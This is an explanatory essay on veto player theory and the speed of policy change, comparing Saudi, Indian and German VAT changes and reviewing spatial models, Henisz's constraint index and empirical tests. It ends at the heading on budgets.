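# How veto players, the separation of powers and regime type affect the speed of policy change

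## What has to happen before a policy changes

Before a government can change a policy, a certain number of people have to agree to the change or at least let it pass. That number depends partly on the constitution and partly on parties, regional governments, courts and the habits of rulers. Political scientists study whether a country where many people can block a change alters its laws less often, in smaller steps or later than a country where one person decides. Consumption taxes are a good first example because most governments levy one and adjust it occasionally.

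In Saudi Arabia, only the King has to approve a change to such a tax. The Basic Law of 1992, which the Constitute Project's *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)* reproduces in English, makes him the ultimate source of judicial, executive and regulatory power, and he issues and amends laws by royal decree. The Shura Council advises him, but he chooses its members and may dissolve it. The Council of Ministers studies a law before the decree, according to Saudipedia's *Who Enacts Laws in Saudi Arabia?* (2025), but it cannot block the law because the King appoints the ministers and can dismiss them. On 11 May 2020 the government announced a royal order that raised value-added tax (VAT) from 5 to 15 per cent, and the new rate applied from 1 July, as Saudi Gazette reported in *New VAT rate comes into effect in Saudi Arabia* (2020).

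India needed far more agreement for its goods and services tax (GST), a national tax that replaced seven federal taxes and eight state ones. The finance minister announced it in the 2006 budget speech, with a start date of 1 April 2010, according to a timeline from PIB, the government's press office. The states would have to give up taxing powers, which required a constitutional amendment approved by both chambers of parliament, at least half of the state legislatures and the President. *The GST Saga* (2024), from India's Ministry of Finance, describes what followed. A first bill reached parliament in March 2011 but lapsed when the lower house was dissolved in May 2014, with the centre and the states still arguing, above all over compensation for the states' lost revenue. A new government introduced a second bill that December, which included five years of compensation. Both chambers had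 passed it by 8 August 2016, half the states ratified it within weeks, and the President signed it on 8 September. Even then, the Supreme Court could have struck down the amendment. The tax began on 1 July 2017, more than seven years late.

The amendment also settled who must agree to later rate changes, which are the closer comparison with the Saudi decree. A GST Council of national and state ministers decides these changes by a three-quarters majority of weighted votes. The central government holds a third of the weight, so the states cannot reach three quarters without it. The states share the other two thirds equally, and any group of them with more than a quarter of the total can block the central government. If all 31 states and territories on the founding council vote, blocking takes twelve of them. In its first ten months the council never voted, because the finance minister, who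 chaired it, insisted on consensus, which gave every state something close to a veto.

A policy change that needs several approvals can still pass within weeks, as one did in Germany in the same summer as the Saudi increase. The German government wanted to cut VAT from 19 to 16 per cent to revive spending during the pandemic. It needed a majority in the Bundestag, the national parliament, and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of regional governments. The finance ministry wrote to the other ministries about the bill on 6 June (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2020). Both chambers approved it on 29 June, and the cut applied two days later. According to the Bundesrat's minutes (*Plenarprotokoll 991*, 2020), Volker Bouffier, the premier of Hesse, remarked on the record time, with the Bundestag voting in the morning and the regions that afternoon, without the usual committee stage. He also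 welcomed the federal government's offer to bear the lost revenue for 2020. Stephan Weil, the premier of Lower Saxony, doubted that prices would fall across the board but supported the package anyway.

A dispute over compensation for regional governments had held up India's tax for years. Germany settled the same issue, for one year at least, in about three weeks. The Germans had a much smaller change to agree on, and both premiers described the emergency they faced in the same terms. No one could have predicted any of this just by counting the bodies that had to consent.

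### Status quo, veto players and agenda setters

Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if nobody agrees on a new one. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) distinguishes institutional veto players, which a constitution creates, from partisan ones, which party politics creates. The American House, Senate and President are institutional veto players. The parties in a West European coalition are partisan ones, because the government loses its majority for a bill if one of them refuses to support it. The German tax cut needed the agreement of both kinds, because two party groups governed together in the Bundestag, and the Bundesrat also had to consent. The Shura Council is neither kind, because the King can change policy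 without its agreement.

Some vetoes can be overridden. The US Congress, for example, can override the President's with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The list of possible veto players is also open-ended. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) at first sets aside courts, influential ministers and army officers because they may or may not matter in a particular country. That is a sensible way to begin comparing democracies, but in an autocracy ministers and officers may be the only people able to stop the ruler, so anyone applying the theory there has to start with them.

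An agenda setter is the actor who chooses which proposal the others must accept or reject. This power is valuable because the agenda setter can work out which proposals the others would accept and pick the one it likes best. A veto without this power is weaker. Tsebelis traces the point to Livy, the Roman historian, who wrote that the tribunes of the common people had become objects of contempt because they could only forbid, while their opponents held executive power. The agenda setter's advantage shrinks as the range of acceptable proposals narrows, and it disappears when the veto players cannot agree on any proposal.

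### Where the vetoes come from

In parliamentary government, voters elect a parliament, and the government stays in office only while parliament tolerates it. The government normally drafts the bills and so acts as agenda setter. In presidential government, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, and neither can remove the other merely for disagreeing about policy. The legislature writes the bills, and the president signs or vetoes them. Tsebelis therefore concludes that parliaments have more power over legislation in presidential systems, while governments have more in parliamentary ones.

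Under the separation of powers, different bodies make law, carry it out and judge disputes, and each has some check on the others. Presidential systems separate all three functions, while parliamentary systems let the same majority control lawmaking and the executive but keep the courts separate.

Federalism divides authority between a national government and regions whose powers that government cannot take back on its own. Federal countries usually have a second chamber that represents the regions, or a rule requiring more than a simple majority, and with either one a national law needs wider agreement to pass.

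Judicial review is the power of courts to suspend or strike down laws and executive acts. Courts often exercise this veto only after a policy has been adopted and somebody brings a case.

A country's regime type and number of parties don't by themselves show how many veto players it has. Tsebelis groups the United States, a presidential system with two parties, with Italy, a parliamentary system with many, because both have several veto players. Greece and the United Kingdom each have one, the party with the parliamentary majority.

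The British and Greek examples matter for any comparison of democracy with autocracy because a democracy can be consolidated without having many veto players. It is consolidated when all major actors accept elections and constitutional limits as binding. In a personalist autocracy, one ruler controls policy and appointments without an effective check from party, military or legislature. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, military or other body can constrain the ruler.

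Real governments are often hard to place on the range from consolidated democracy to personalist autocracy. The articles on lawmaking in Saudi Arabia's Basic Law place no formal check on the king. But the Basic Law also reserves the throne for the founder's sons and grandsons. A ruling family can restrain a king without having a vote on his decrees, and a constitution is poor evidence of whether it does.

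### Five meanings of speed

People who call a government fast may have any of five things in mind, and the three tax changes rank differently on each.

In the most literal sense, the speed of policy change is the time from proposal to adoption. International IDEA's *Presidential Veto Powers* places adoption at enactment or promulgation, the formal act that turns a proposal into law. The start is harder to date. India's second amendment bill took nearly 21 months from its introduction to the President's signature, but the idea had been government policy for about ten years. Germany's cut took 23 days from the ministry's letter to the final vote. The Saudi increase has no publicly known start date, because officials and the King deliberate in private and the public learns of a proposal only once it is an order. Comparing countries by number of days therefore makes autocracies look faster than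 they are, because it counts the debates that democracies hold in public but misses those that autocracies hold in private.

A second meaning is the number of changes a year, and a third is the size of each change. The two can move in opposite directions. Tsebelis compared legislation on working time and working conditions across parliamentary democracies and found that countries with few veto players passed a larger number of significant laws, while the total number of laws rose with the number of veto players. A parliament that passes many laws may therefore be making only small changes. Size is also hard to measure. The Saudi order changed a rate by ten percentage points and the German act changed one by three, but India's reform, which replaced fifteen taxes, has no equivalent figure.

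Once a decision is made, it still has to be implemented. The German cut took effect two days after the vote, and the Saudi increase 51 days after it was announced. India needed almost ten months after the President's signature, during which the national parliament and the state legislatures passed further laws. Jammu and Kashmir followed six days after the launch. A ruler's signature does not remove the need for this kind of work. When Saudi Arabia first adopted VAT, the royal decree came one day after the cabinet had approved the underlying agreement among the Gulf states, according to PwC's *KSA* bulletin (2017). The tax took effect eleven months later, on 1 January 2018, according to the *Value Added Tax (VAT) Law* from ZATCA, the Saudi tax authority.

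The last meaning is the time until reversal. The Bundestag's finance committee, in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2020), recommended the German cut only for the six months to 31 December 2020. Because of this expiry date, the return to 19 per cent needed nobody's consent, while keeping 16 per cent would have required a new agreement, which a veto could have blocked. Without an expiry date, reversal normally requires the same consent as adoption did, so the obstacles that delay a policy may later preserve it.

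In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) considers decisions that rest with one person, such as a dictator or the leader of a disciplined party. Policy then follows that person's preferences, and nothing protects it from changing when those preferences shift or when a successor wants something different.

### What the theory predicts

Tsebelis's central term is policy stability, the difficulty of making a significant change to the status quo. It rises with the number of veto players, the distance between their preferences and the internal unity of each. The theory predicts whether change is possible and how large it can be. Tsebelis wrote in 1995, adapting a remark by the political scientist V. O. Key, that the potential for change does not guarantee change, whereas its absence rules change out. A government with many veto players whose preferences are far apart will not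 make large reforms, but even a government with one veto player may go for years without wanting to make them.

None of this predicts how many days or months a change will take, though readers have often assumed it does. The Russell Sage Foundation, in its profile *George Tsebelis*, described the theory as concerned with "the pace of legislative change". Häge (2012), in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council*, objects to using models of this type to explain how long decisions take, because the models leave out time. In them, fully informed decision-makers compare a proposal with the status quo and vote at once. The status quo changes immediately unless it lies in the core, the set of policies that nobody can change because at least one veto player would lose from any move.

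More vetoes may still mean longer waits, since each additional person with a veto has to be consulted and perhaps won over with concessions. Some evidence supports this. Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, studied 2,200 American bills from 1949 to 2010 and found that divided government, in which different parties control the presidency and at least part of Congress, added about 60 days on average. In the European Union, Schulz and König (2000) found that majority voting among the member governments shortened the time between proposal and decision, and that involving the European Parliament lengthened it. These results are consistent with the theory, but it predicts them only with an extra assumption about how long bargaining takes, and Germany's three weeks show that this assumption can fail.

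The one-person model provides a simple argument that a government needing fewer people's agreement is both quicker to change policy and an easier target for AI-enabled influence. AI-enabled influence is the use of AI, whether directed by people or by an AI system, to change what decision-makers or the public believe, want or do. If policy follows one person's wishes, a persuader can change the policy by changing those wishes, whereas a persuader facing several veto players has to win over each one who would otherwise refuse. This reasoning underlies the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that dictators are the easier target. But the same model leaves the ruler free to change course again as soon as somebody else is more persuasive.

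## How the number and distance of veto players limit change

Suppose three parties govern together and each can bring the government down. They have to decide what share of childcare costs the state should pay, so the possible policies form a line from 0 to 100 per cent. Each party has an ideal point, the policy it likes best. One wants 30 per cent, another 50 and the third 70. In Tsebelis's 1995 model, a party judges policies only by their distance from its ideal point. The party at 50 is therefore indifferent between 40 and 60, and it prefers anything between them to either.

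If the state now pays 40 per cent, the party that wants 30 would accept anything between 20 and 40, because those policies are closer to 30 than the status quo is. For the same reason, the party that wants 50 would accept anything between 40 and 60, and the party that wants 70 would accept anything above 40. The winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo, is therefore empty, and the state goes on paying 40 per cent. The same happens with any status quo in the range from 30 to 70, called the core, because the party that wants 70 would reject a decrease and the party that wants 30 would reject an increase.

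Now suppose that the state pays 90 per cent. The party at 30 would accept almost any cut, the party at 50 anything between 10 and 90, and the party at 70 anything between 50 and 90, so any policy between 50 and 90 can pass. The same three parties could not change policy at all when the state paid 40 per cent, but now they can cut its share by almost 40 points. If the state paid 72 per cent, just outside the core, they could cut its share by less than four points, because the party at 70 would refuse anything below 68.

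How far policy can move thus depends on how far the status quo lies outside the core. Adding parties between 30 and 70 makes no difference, and a government of twenty such parties could still move policy from 90 to just above 50. A policy can end up outside the core when circumstances change and the law does not. In June 2020, every party and regional government whose consent was needed in Germany preferred a temporary VAT cut to keeping the usual 19 per cent rate, so the number of vetoes hardly mattered.

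An expiry date can have the same effect. Tsebelis notes that "status quo" is shorthand for whatever happens by default, which may be worse for everyone than the existing policy. If the childcare law expired in December and the state then paid nothing, all three parties would accept anything up to 60 per cent, although none of them could have changed the figure of 40 per cent while the law had no expiry date.

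### Who makes the offer

The winset contains every policy that could pass, and the agenda setter chooses from it by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With a status quo of 90, the party at 70 would propose 70, and the other two would accept because they prefer 70 to 90. Either of the other two would propose a figure just above 50, the lowest that the party at 70 would accept. The choice of agenda setter therefore changes the outcome by almost 20 points, compared with less than two when the status quo is 72.

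Outside such simple cases, an observer seldom knows exactly what the agenda setter wants. For example, several ministers or parties may have shaped a government's bill. Tsebelis therefore concentrates on how much policy could change. Predicting where it will end up takes more information than researchers usually have when they compare countries.

### Why distance can matter more than number

The party at 50 made no difference to what could pass in any of these examples. If both outer parties prefer a proposal to the status quo, their ideal points lie on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the proposal and the status quo. Any party between them is also on that side and will agree. Tsebelis calls this absorption, meaning that a veto player adds no constraint if its preferences lie within the range of the others' preferences. He proves that the rule also holds for policies with several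 dimensions, where a dividing line or plane replaces the midpoint.

The number of veto players can be a misleading guide to how hard change is, because some may be absorbed by others. Two parties at 10 and 90 have a core 80 points wide, while ten parties spread between 45 and 55 have a core 10 points wide. If the existing veto players stay where they are, adding another never makes change easier, and it makes change harder only if the new player would reject a change that all the others would accept.

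To count a country's veto players, Tsebelis starts with the institutional ones. Where a stable coalition controls a chamber, he replaces the chamber with the coalition's parties. He then removes every player that the others absorb, meaning one whose veto adds no further constraint. The French president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances, for example, matters little when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When François Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing majority, it had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

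### When a veto player is a group

Parties and chambers contain many people, who usually decide by majority vote. If a policy has two parts, such as the level of childcare support and the number of nursery places, different majorities can form behind different packages. Tsebelis represents such a group by its yolk, a circle near the middle of the members' ideal points. It is the smallest circle that intersects every line with a majority of those points on each side, counting points on the line itself. A single person whose ideal point is at distance *d* from the status quo accepts only proposals within *d* of that point. A group whose yolk has radius *r* and a centre at distance *d* from the status quo may accept some proposals as far as *d* + 2*r* from that centre.

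This is the basis for the claim that cohesion, the similarity of views inside a veto player, makes policy more stable. A divided group has a larger yolk and can agree to more changes, though not necessarily to large ones. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while small changes were possible later. He argues that the president and the two chambers could have changed nothing if the House and Senate had each been one person, but that some modest changes could pass because each chamber could form more than one majority. The effect reverses when a group needs a supermajority, because its members must then have fairly similar views to assemble the votes.

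The voting rule also determines whether each member has a veto. Until the late 1980s the governments of the European Community in practice decided by unanimity, so each one was a veto player. The Single European Act, signed in 1986, introduced qualified majority voting on many subjects. An objecting government could now be outvoted, and the Council of Ministers became one collective veto player. Tsebelis credits this change with the hundreds of laws that completed the single market within about five years.

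### Whom a persuader has to win over

Suppose a campaigner wants to raise the state's share of childcare costs from 40 to 55 per cent. A party prefers 55 to 40 if its ideal point is above 47.5, the midpoint. The parties at 50 and 70 already prefer 55, so the campaigner only has to move the party at 30, by more than 17.5 points. Moving the party at 70 to 100 would not help, because it already supports the change.

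A campaigner needs to persuade only the parties that would block the proposal. If there were a second party at 35, the campaigner would have to persuade both. If the reluctant party moved only to 40, policy would stay at 40, and if it moved to 45, the most that could pass would be just under 50. If it moved to 48, policy would shift to nearly 56 if the party at 70 made the proposal, but only to 50 if the party at 50 did.

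A lone ruler who prefers 40, where policy already stands, would have to shift by 15 points to prefer 55. In both cases, one actor has to be persuaded to shift by a similar amount. Partial persuasion has different effects, however. If the ruler comes to prefer 45, policy moves to 45, but the first ten points of movement by the party at 30 don't change policy.

It can take much less persuasion to stop a change. If the status quo is 90 and the other parties propose 55, a party whose ideal point is 70 will accept, because 55 is closer to 70 than 90 is. If its ideal point rose above 72.5, a shift of only 2.5 points, it would reject 55 but still agree to a smaller cut.

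Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to constitutional amendments in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*. In his example, seven legislators stand at points 1 to 7 on a line, and an amendment needs five votes. Opinion then shifts far to the right, taking three legislators beyond the old spectrum, but the legislator at 3 moves only slightly. No five legislators can agree on a move to the right without that legislator, so the constitution can move only as far as that legislator has. If an amendment needs six votes, the legislator at 2 must also agree, and the constitution stays the same because that legislator has not moved.

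### What each extra veto player adds

These examples depend on the players' positions. To isolate the effect of number, suppose that the ideal points of *N* veto players fall independently and uniformly at random on a line of length 1. The points cut the line into *N* + 1 pieces, and by symmetry each piece has an expected length of 1/(*N* + 1). The core runs from the lowest point to the highest, so it includes every piece except the two at the ends, and its expected width is (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1).

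That gives an expected core width of 0 for one player, 1/3 of the line for two, 1/2 for three and 3/5 for four. Each new player adds less than the one before because a player who falls within the range of the existing ones is absorbed and does not widen the core, and this becomes more likely as the range grows. The chance of falling outside the range is two in three for the third player, one in two for the fourth and one in five for the tenth. If the status quo also falls at random, the expected width of the core equals the probability that nothing can pass.

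Actual veto players do not take positions at random. Parties tend to form coalitions with parties they agree with, so another coalition partner may widen the core less than the formula predicts. Two hostile parties that control different chambers may have a core much wider than a third of the line. The formula is most useful for showing that the fifth veto player in one country should not be treated as equal to the second in another.

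### Henisz's index of political constraints

Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, used a related calculation to score real countries. He was interested in investors, who may hesitate to build a power station if the government can easily change the rules afterwards. His score is one minus the expected range of policies that all the veto players would accept in place of the status quo.

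For an executive and a single legislative chamber, he places the two ideal points and the status quo, in each of their six possible orders, at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of the line, the average positions of three random points. In two orders the status quo is in the middle, so the players want to move it in opposite directions and the constraint is 1. In the other four the status quo is at one end, so the players can agree on a range half the length of the line and the constraint is 1/2. The average over the six orders is 2/3.

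Henisz gives 4/5 for three veto players, 13/15 for four and 19/21 for five. These values fit the formula 1 − 4/((*N* + 1)(*N* + 2)). The status quo lies at one end of the *N* + 1 points with probability 2/(*N* + 1). When it does, the players can agree on a range twice as wide as the gap between the status quo and the nearest player. That gap averages 1/(*N* + 2), so the range averages 2/(*N* + 2). Multiplying this average by the probability gives the amount subtracted from one.

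| Veto players | Expected width of the core | Henisz's score before party adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 (0.33) | 2/3 (0.67) |
| 3 | 1/2 (0.50) | 4/5 (0.80) |
| 4 | 3/5 (0.60) | 13/15 (0.87) |
| 5 | 2/3 (0.67) | 19/21 (0.90) |

The scores are higher than the core widths because they also reflect how little the players can agree on when change is possible. Both columns level off in much the same way, except at the top. The formula would give a lone ruler 1/3, but Henisz assigns 0 because, he argues, an unchecked executive can always obtain its ideal policy. That is a sensible argument about power, but assigning 0 makes the step from one veto player to two twice as large as it would be under the formula. This matters when comparing autocracies with democracies, because half of that step comes from Henisz's decision rather than from the formula.

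Henisz then adjusts the scores for parties. He measures how divided a legislature is by the probability that two members picked at random belong to different parties. If the executive's party controls a single chamber and this probability is 1/4, the constraint is a quarter of 2/3, or 1/6. If the opposition controls the chamber, he reverses the adjustment, because a united opposition can resist more effectively. *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz 2005) keeps this method for a later version that includes only the executive and up to two legislative chambers.

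The adjusted score can indicate a constraint where Tsebelis would see none. If a party holds 55 of 100 seats and also controls the executive, the country scores 0.33 when the opposition is one party with 45 seats and 0.42 when it is three parties with 15 seats each. The governing party needs no more votes in the second case than in the first, and under Tsebelis's rules the country has one veto player in both.

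Courts make an even larger difference. In the 2000 version, which also covers courts and regional governments, Britain averages 0.74 for 1990 to 1994 and the United States 0.85, although Tsebelis counts only one veto player in Britain. Henisz assumed for these scores that any court strong enough to act as a check was fully independent. He also calculated scores for 44 countries using the appointment records of senior judges, which lowers Britain to 0.29 but the United States only to 0.77. Saudi Arabia scores 0 in the main version, while the United Arab Emirates scores 0.67, presumably because its member emirates count as a second veto. QoG's *Political Constraints Index V*, which researchers can still download, also includes courts and regions, so a country's score depends heavily on the edition used.

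### Objections to the model

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) thinks the basic claim, that people with a veto will use it against policies they dislike, is close to common sense. The hard part is identifying who has a veto and what they want without inferring it from the result. His example is a study of pension reform, which found that the British government had made concessions even though it seemed to face no veto player. The study explained this by splitting the executive into several players. With that much freedom to define the players, an analyst can attribute almost any compromise to a veto.

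Tsebelis's counting rules partly answer this objection because they limit what an analyst can decide after the event, but applying them still requires judgement. Tsebelis normally counts a coalition party as a veto player even if the coalition does not need its votes, because its partners cannot ignore it politically. He accepts that such a party is not a veto player when it dislikes a policy but does not want to cause a crisis over it. An analyst has to know the coalition well to tell which case applies.

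It can be just as hard to tell whether a player is absorbed and so adds no constraint. Politicians often choose judges who share their principles, but Ganghof points out that people with the same principles may still want different laws, so the judges may still constrain them. German parties and judges both believe in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties nearly always favour some unequal treatment because they also have to think about budgets and elections. The Constitutional Court must find a position it can defend in law, and it became an important veto player on taxation.

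Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the number of vetoes. After the United States cut its income tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand under Labour governments that did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Tsebelis attributes the size of their cuts partly to single-party government. Ganghof replies that finance ministers had changed their minds about the effects of high tax rates, and that the Australian government also needed the Senate's consent. He argues that the Senate's veto made little difference because government and opposition had come to want similar policies.

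The model can accommodate this because it allows ideal points to move and shows what becomes possible when they do. But it treats the movement as happening beforehand. That is a serious gap for anyone interested in persuasion, because one convincing argument about a policy's effects might move several veto players at once. Ganghof and Schulze's *Institutionen und Vetospieler* lists complete information among the assumptions of the pure theory. Under that assumption, a party in the childcare example knows exactly what 55 per cent would mean and whether it would be better off. Parties without that knowledge might reject a change that would suit them or accept one that would not.

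Another objection is that politicians care about more than policy. An opposition party may block a reform it mildly likes because voters would give the government the credit. Ganghof describes this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is one, because a party accepts any improvement, however small. Suppose the party at 70 is in opposition, controls a second chamber and has a ratio of 0.6. With a status quo of 90, it will accept only policies within 12 points of its ideal, so the winset shrinks from 50–90 to 58–82.

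A small coalition partner that wants to stay in office may have a ratio above one. With a status quo of 40, the party at 30 would accept 42 if its ratio were 1.2, even though it prefers 40. Policy could then move from inside the core without any change in the party's views on childcare. For the same reason, two chambers with identical legal powers can differ in how willing they are to accept change. Minor parties have usually held the deciding votes in the Australian Senate. They have no prospect of forming a government, so Ganghof argues that they gain little by obstructing one. A main opposition party with the same number of votes might gain a lot from obstruction.

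In reply to the claim that politicians mostly want office, Tsebelis argues that voters choose among them partly by the policies they propose, so even a politician who cares only about re-election has to care about policy. This explains why parties take positions and defend them, but it does not show that they will accept every small improvement on the status quo. Tsebelis also sets aside cases in which a player receives a specific payoff for agreeing, though such payoffs are common. For example, a model that considered only the tax itself would leave out the compensation that helped to win over India's states.

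Trades between issues cause a similar problem. In his usual diagrams, Tsebelis gives every part of a policy equal weight for every player. But if one party cares mainly about childcare and another mainly about defence, each can give way on the other's issue. Ganghof notes that even many veto players could then agree easily. He concludes that the theory may work better as a framework for analysis than as a claim that tests could refute. Researchers usually have only rough scores for parties' left-right positions, so they can blame a failed prediction on the scores rather than the theory.

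## What happens when the theory is tested on real laws

Parliaments pass many acts that only rename an agency or correct a date, so a test of the theory needs a list of laws that changed policy. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis drew up such a list for working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He used the International Labour Organization's database of national laws and an encyclopedia of labour law to identify 75 significant laws and decrees. He measured each government's ideological range, the left-right distance between its two most distant veto players. The veto players were usually coalition parties, but he also counted presidents with a veto and second chambers with both a veto and a different majority. Governments with a wider range passed fewer significant laws, even after he allowed for how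 long each government lasted and how far its views were from its predecessor's.

By Ganghof's reading, the most divided government passed only about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship also lost statistical significance without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four had been in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws. With only 75 laws in the data, a few unusual governments can strongly affect the result.

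Studies that count minor laws as well as major ones have conflicting results on whether more veto players go with more laws or fewer. Tsebelis found that countries with more veto players passed more laws in total, but he also cites Amie Kreppel's study of Italy, where parliament passed fewer laws when more parties shared the government. The results may differ between countries and within Italy because countries vary in how much they regulate by statute.

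### A larger test

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) compiled a much larger sample in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. Their assistants read more than 1,000 country reports, mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that writes for investors and governments. They recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 West European countries over some 20 years from the mid-1980s. They counted specific changes, such as a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit, but not vague promises to fight unemployment. They counted each change separately, even if one bill contained several. The average country carried out 17.7 reforms a year.

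The researchers compared each country with itself in other years, which removed the effect of permanent features such as the electoral system. Across all types of government, ideological range made almost no difference to the number of reforms. It mattered only in minimal winning cabinets, which hold a majority but would lose it if any party left. In these cabinets, which made up just over half of the observations, the expected number of reforms fell from about 21 a year at the narrowest range in the data to about 14 at the widest. In the other cabinets, the data did not support the pure form of the theory, which counts every governing party, and no opposition party, as a veto player.

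To see why the type of cabinet matters, suppose that three parties with 40, 15 and 5 of a parliament's 100 seats govern together. If the smallest leaves, the other two still have a majority. Tsebelis would normally count it as a veto player anyway, but the political scientist Kaare Strøm, whom Angelova and colleagues cite, doubts that such a surplus party can credibly threaten to leave. If it is small and far from the centre, it has little chance of joining another government, so it would give up its ministries and influence for nothing. A surplus coalition may therefore appear deeply divided even though its larger parties can pass the laws they want.

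A single party that governs with 40 seats has an ideological range of zero, but it needs 11 more votes for every law. Tsebelis argues that minority governments are usually near the centre and can pick allies on either side. However, opposition parties may refuse to help so that the government gets no credit, or they may expect to do well in an early election and demand concessions for keeping the government in office. Curini and Zucchini's model performed considerably better when they counted the opposition parties that supported minority cabinets as veto players.

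These explanations keep the idea that parties use their vetoes, but they give up Tsebelis's simple rule for counting them. The same split had already appeared in his own labour-law data, where the effect was statistically significant only in minimal winning cabinets, so the explanations do not seem to be mere excuses for a failed test.

Second chambers are harder to include in these tests because their power can vary from bill to bill. On 29 November 2002 the German Bundesrat rejected two bills from the Hartz reforms, a set of changes to the labour market. One needed its consent, but the Bundestag could still pass the other by voting a second time. Angelova and colleagues therefore left such vetoes out of their main analysis, so their results concern disagreement among governing parties and provide little evidence about the separation of powers.

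### When governments want reform

A government also needs a reason to change policy. Angelova and colleagues tested two reasons, a bad economy and a status quo far from the government's own views. Nobody can place a country's whole body of tax and welfare law on a left-right scale, so they used the average position of its governments over the previous four years as a proxy for the status quo. The table gives the estimates from their best-fitting model. Ideological range runs from 0 to about 4.6 points in their data, and half of the observations are below one point.

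| Condition | Change in reforms a year | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of ideological range, minimal winning cabinet | −1.74 | −2.69 to −0.80 |
| One more point of ideological range, surplus or minority cabinet | +0.48 | −0.71 to +1.67 |
| One more point of distance from earlier governments | +1.92 | +0.71 to +3.12 |
| Year in which the economy shrank | +3.40 | +1.07 to +5.74 |
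| Year with unemployment above 11.6 per cent | +3.25 | +0.10 to +6.39 |

A recession brought about as many extra reforms as narrowing the gap between a minimal winning cabinet's outer parties by two points would. Part of this increase may arise because analysts who write for investors may list economic measures more carefully when the economy is in trouble. But a real increase in reforms during recessions fits Germany's emergency tax cut of 2020.

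A change of government had a similar effect. Austrian reforms peaked in 2000, when a coalition of the People's Party and the right-wing Freedom Party replaced a long-standing one between the People's Party and the Social Democrats. This also fits veto player theory, because the winset grows as the status quo moves away from the veto players. A like-minded predecessor will already have made many of the changes that a new government's parties could agree on.

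Even so, disagreement among governing parties explained little of the variation in reform. Angelova and colleagues started with a model that included the economy and the distance from earlier governments. Adding the governing parties' ideological range, and letting its effect differ by type of cabinet, improved the fit only from 0.301 to 0.313, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Other tests on laws have had mixed results. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 rich countries from 1973 to 2000. He assumed that the responsible minister sets the agenda, and found that veto players limited how far ministers could move policy towards their own party's goals. According to Angelova and colleagues, Conley and Bekafigo found that veto players had only a marginal effect on significant bills in Ireland, and Boockmann found no effect on whether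 17 democracies ratified international labour conventions.

### How long bills take

To measure how long reforms take, researchers need the dates of individual bills, not just a count of reforms. The data must include failed bills, because a sample of successful ones leaves out those that vetoes stopped. Herbert Döring's research group, which supplied Tsebelis's data on labour laws, also collected failed bills for this reason, as *Data Base and Sampling* explains.

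In *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, Däubler (2008) followed bills on pensions, family benefits, care for the elderly and similar entitlements in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. Of 600 bills, he analysed the 146 from cabinets and the 195 from governing parties' members of parliament or, in Germany, their parliamentary groups. Only about a quarter of these government-party bills became law. They were less likely to pass when more parties shared office, when those parties stood further apart, and when the opposition controlled a second chamber whose consent the bill needed. Däubler found no clear effect when the opposition controlled the second chamber but the bill did not need its consent.

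None of these conditions affected cabinet bills, 95.9 per cent of which became law. The number of parties predicted the fate of government-party bills slightly better than ideological distance did, although Tsebelis's theory would suggest the opposite.

Däubler describes the effect on government-party bills as delay, but his method cannot fully separate delay from defeat. He follows each bill from introduction to adoption, and if a bill fails or expires, he records only that it had not been adopted by then. A factor that slows bills therefore looks much the same as one that makes them less likely to pass. Since three quarters of the government-party bills failed, much of the apparent delay may be defeat. Däubler also reports only the direction of the effects, so his results don't show how many days each extra party adds.

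Däubler times cabinet bills only from when they reach parliament, so the results don't show that six parties can legislate as fast as one. Belgium had a six-party cabinet from 1999, and its ministers had to settle their differences before they sent a bill to parliament. Ministries draft cabinet bills and consult interest groups, and the cabinet then agrees on a text. Suppose this takes two years in Belgium and two months in Britain, and each parliament then needs four months. Däubler would count four months for both. The dates of India's second GST bill also leave out years of earlier bargaining.

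Some conflicts don't appear in the data because a cabinet may drop a proposal that a coalition partner or the second chamber would reject, or let a member of parliament introduce it instead. The cabinet may also delay the proposal, since coalitions tend to introduce less controversial ones early in their term. In Belgium, parliament can let the cabinet regulate a subject itself, and bills granting this power passed faster than others. Däubler suggests that cabinets are more likely to use such powers when they face difficult veto players.

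Cabinet agreements do not always hold. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Agenda 2010, which included cuts to unemployment benefits, set off a revolt within his own Social Democratic Party. He had so much trouble finding majorities that he called an early election in 2005.

Other studies of how long bills take disagree, partly because they mix different kinds of bills. Martin and Vanberg, whom Däubler cites, found that bills on subjects that divided the coalition took longer in Germany and the Netherlands, and that parliaments changed them more often. Becker and Saalfeld found no delay from veto players, but they assumed that the same factors affect government and private bills equally, an assumption that Däubler's results contradict. Members of the US Congress often introduce bills before they have a majority, so more of the bargaining happens after introduction and counts toward the bill's measured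 duration. That may be one reason Hughes and Carlson could detect a delay under divided government.

### Do vetoes freeze budgets?

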